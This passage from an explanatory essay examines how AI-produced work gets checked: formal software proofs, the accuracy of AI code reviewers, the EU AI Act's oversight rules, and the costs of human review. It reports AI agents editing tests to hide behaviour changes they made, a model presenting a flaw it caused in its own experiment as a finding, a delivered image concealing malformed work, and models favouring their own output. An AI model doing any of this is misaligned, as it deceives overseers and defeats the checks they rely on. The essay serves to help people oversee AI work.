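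The check also does not show whether anyone understands the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they looked forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas. Mathematicians can already rely on the result, but they need to understand those ideas to know what else the same methods might solve.

### Proofs about software

Formal proofs about software used to take a huge amount of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude has now proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), an average of almost 1.5 million per library.

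The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Such tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. An eight-byte input has about 18 billion billion possible values, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need nearly 600 years to try them all.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that each of 239 test programs that call the libraries finishes normally on inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a mathematical model of one kind of processor and of the Linux operating system. They don't show that the libraries are safe in general, because a function that no test program calls could still contain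 a fault, and so could the real hardware.

A program can also finish normally and give the wrong answer. Not crashing is a good requirement for almost any software, so the researchers could reuse it. A requirement to charge the customer the right amount depends on the company's prices, contracts and tax rules, which someone has to write down precisely. It is easy to leave something out. For example, if a sorting program is only required to put its output in order, it can meet the requirement by throwing away every item and returning an empty list. The requirement must also say that the output contains the same items as the input.

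Agents can also change the requirement their work is checked against. Osmani warns of agents that alter a program's behavior and then "fix" the test that would have exposed the change. He advises reviewers to read changes to tests more carefully than changes to code. The same precaution makes sense for formal specifications, because a successful check means very little if the agent that writes the proof can also edit the statement it has to prove.

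### How accurate AI reviewers are

Most work has no precise specification, so companies increasingly ask one AI system to judge what another has produced. AI reviewers are fast and do not get tired, but their accuracy is harder to establish, partly because the published measurements disagree. Osmani cites a benchmark from early 2026 in which about half of the problems reported by one leading tool, CodeRabbit, were real. In another benchmark, CodeRabbit found 44 percent of the bugs, while a competitor, Greptile, found 82 percent but raised more false alarms. An engineer who tried both on real projects found that Greptile raised almost no false alarms. A company evidently has to test these tools on its own code.

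Anthropic reports that its engineers marked less than 1 percent of its automated reviewer's findings as incorrect. The tool therefore wastes little of the engineers' time, but this figure does not measure how many faults it missed. The company also reports that the share of code changes that received a substantive review rose from 16 to 54 percent after it introduced the tool. Almost half of the changes still received no substantive review from a person or a machine.

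The engineer who compared CodeRabbit and Greptile also ran two other tools, on 146 proposed changes. Together the four flagged 617 places in the code, and 93.4 percent of these were flagged by just one tool. Osmani sees this as a strong argument for using different reviewers together, because each finds things the others miss.

The lack of overlap also suggests that the four tools together may have missed many faults. If four reviewers each caught 80 percent of faults independently, only about 3 percent of the faults they found would be found by just one of them. For that share to reach 93.4 percent, each reviewer would have to catch only about 4 percent of faults. That estimate is too pessimistic for these tools, because they specialize in different problems and some of the places they flagged were probably false alarms.

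A separate danger is that a reviewing model will make the same mistakes as the model whose work it checks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so choosing a reviewer from another developer helps less than one might hope. The study tested how models answer questions, not how they review work, but a model seems less likely to recognize a mistake that it would make itself.

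Models may also be biased toward their own work. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. A reviewer with this bias could reject a person's correction and keep the original error. However, the finding is about choosing between two pieces of work, and a model that overrates its own report might still notice that a program is broken.

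*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an error from an earlier round of these tests. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Many reviewers would miss this error because the 22 percent figure matches the data. To catch it, a reviewer has to ask whether the experiment made sense.

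The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace human judges of freelance-style projects with an agent that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. The center concluded that human judges were still necessary. A judge has to notice, for example, when the work looks better in a picture than it is. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the attractive bathroom picture it delivered, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

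### What an imperfect AI reviewer can add

Even a poor AI reviewer can be useful if people are far behind. The team in the earlier examples can read 1,000 changes a month and catches 80 percent of the faults in what it reads. If its agents produce 4,000 changes and 2 percent are faulty, there are 80 faults to find. In this illustration, an AI reviewer reads everything and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good changes, and people then read whatever it has flagged:

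| Arrangement | Changes people read | Faults caught | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI reviewer; people read a random quarter | 1,000 | 16 | 64 |
| AI reviewer flags 80% of the faulty changes | 260 | 51 | 29 |
| AI reviewer flags 40% of the faulty changes | 228 | 26 | 54 |

With the weaker AI reviewer, people still catch more faults than they would alone, while reading less than a quarter as much. But the faults it misses are no longer random. If it has the same blind spot as the agents, it may miss the same fault every month.

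The team can protect itself by spending its remaining time on a random sample of changes that the AI reviewer did not flag. It would find two or three more faults this way with the stronger reviewer and about eight with the weaker one, so the number it finds also shows which kind of reviewer it has.

Osmani uses AI review in roughly this way on open-source projects. An agent sorts proposed changes by risk, and Osmani spends most of the review time on the dangerous ones. A person still decides what to merge and judges whether each change should have been requested, a question AI reviewers tend to miss altogether.

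### Running old and new review side by side

Brokerage firms that switched to computers in 1968 without keeping up their old records had no backup when the computer records turned out to be wrong. A company can avoid the same mistake by having people check the same changes as an AI reviewer for a while before relying on it. The people and the AI reviewer should each reach a verdict before seeing the other's.

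Running both reviews takes less extra work than it would have for the brokers, whose overloaded clerks would have had to keep both sets of books. A company already has people reviewing some of its changes, and the AI reviewer also reviews those changes without taking up their time. The extra human work is mainly settling disagreements between the two reviews. Even a company that is badly behind can compare them on a random sample of changes.

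The comparison is slow because faults are rare. If the sample contains 20 known faults in the first month and the AI reviewer catches 16, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 percent. After five months, with 80 caught out of 100, the range would still be 71 to 87 percent. By then the vendor may have replaced the model behind the tool, and the earlier results may no longer apply. Planting known errors would produce an answer sooner. Neither method finds faults that both people and the AI reviewer overlook, so the company would also have to track problems that appear later.

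It makes sense to hand work over to AI one kind at a time, as Epoch has done on a small scale. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their tests because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step, while the rest of the work has stayed with people.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Some organizations cannot automate all of their review because the law requires human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include selecting job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Ordinary coding agents usually fall outside this category.

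The people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. The act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

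Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep any automatic system logs under their control for at least six months.

Under the act as passed in 2024, these duties would start on August 2, 2026 in areas such as employment and credit, and on August 2, 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

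The act requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A bank could therefore have an AI reviewer examine credit decisions first, provided that a competent person could still overrule the result. But because the act sets no maximum workload, the bank could give one person 2,000 decisions to oversee in an eight-hour day, which leaves about 14 seconds for each. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can. A regulator could still argue that a person with 14 seconds per decision lacks the "necessary support", although the act leaves that to be decided case by case.

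### Whether automation only moves the problem

All these methods still need people to decide what an agent may do, write the specification, test the AI reviewer and investigate the cases it flags. Critics can reasonably say that automated review only moves the problem somewhere harder to see. A mistaken rule lets through every change it covers, not just one bad change as a mistaken approval would. As people read less of the work, they may also lose the knowledge they need to write good rules.

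The reply is that moving the problem can make it much smaller. If people spend F hours a month on rules and tests and an average of r hours on each of n items, then

human hours = F + n × r

A team that spends half an hour reading each of 4,000 changes a month needs 2,000 hours. If it instead spends 300 hours on rules and tests and reads only 5 percent of the changes, it needs 400 hours. At 16,000 changes, reading everything takes 8,000 hours, while the automated approach takes 700. Automation would not be worth it for a small team, since reading everything takes less time below about 630 changes a month. For a large team, the savings could determine whether reviewers can keep up.

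The reply works best when a short rule can replace a lot of reading, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis. It works badly for a legal opinion or a five-year plan, where specifying exactly what would make the work correct may be as hard as judging the finished product. Hong and colleagues found that AI systems also did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones. People are therefore likely to keep the work that takes the most judgment, and each remaining item may take them longer than the average item did before.

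Critics also point out that if one AI system checks another, somebody has to check the reviewer. With formal proofs, this chain of checks can end at a small program that outsiders can rewrite independently and compare with the original. An AI reviewer is as large and opaque as the agent it reviews, so its results have to be tested repeatedly against human judgment.

Widespread use would also concentrate the risk. If thousands of companies relied on the same few models for review, a fault that those models all missed could get into every company's systems. Brokers took a similar risk when they came to depend on one depository, but they could compare its accounts with their own stock records. A company can compare an AI reviewer's judgments with human ones only if it keeps paying people to review some of the work themselves.
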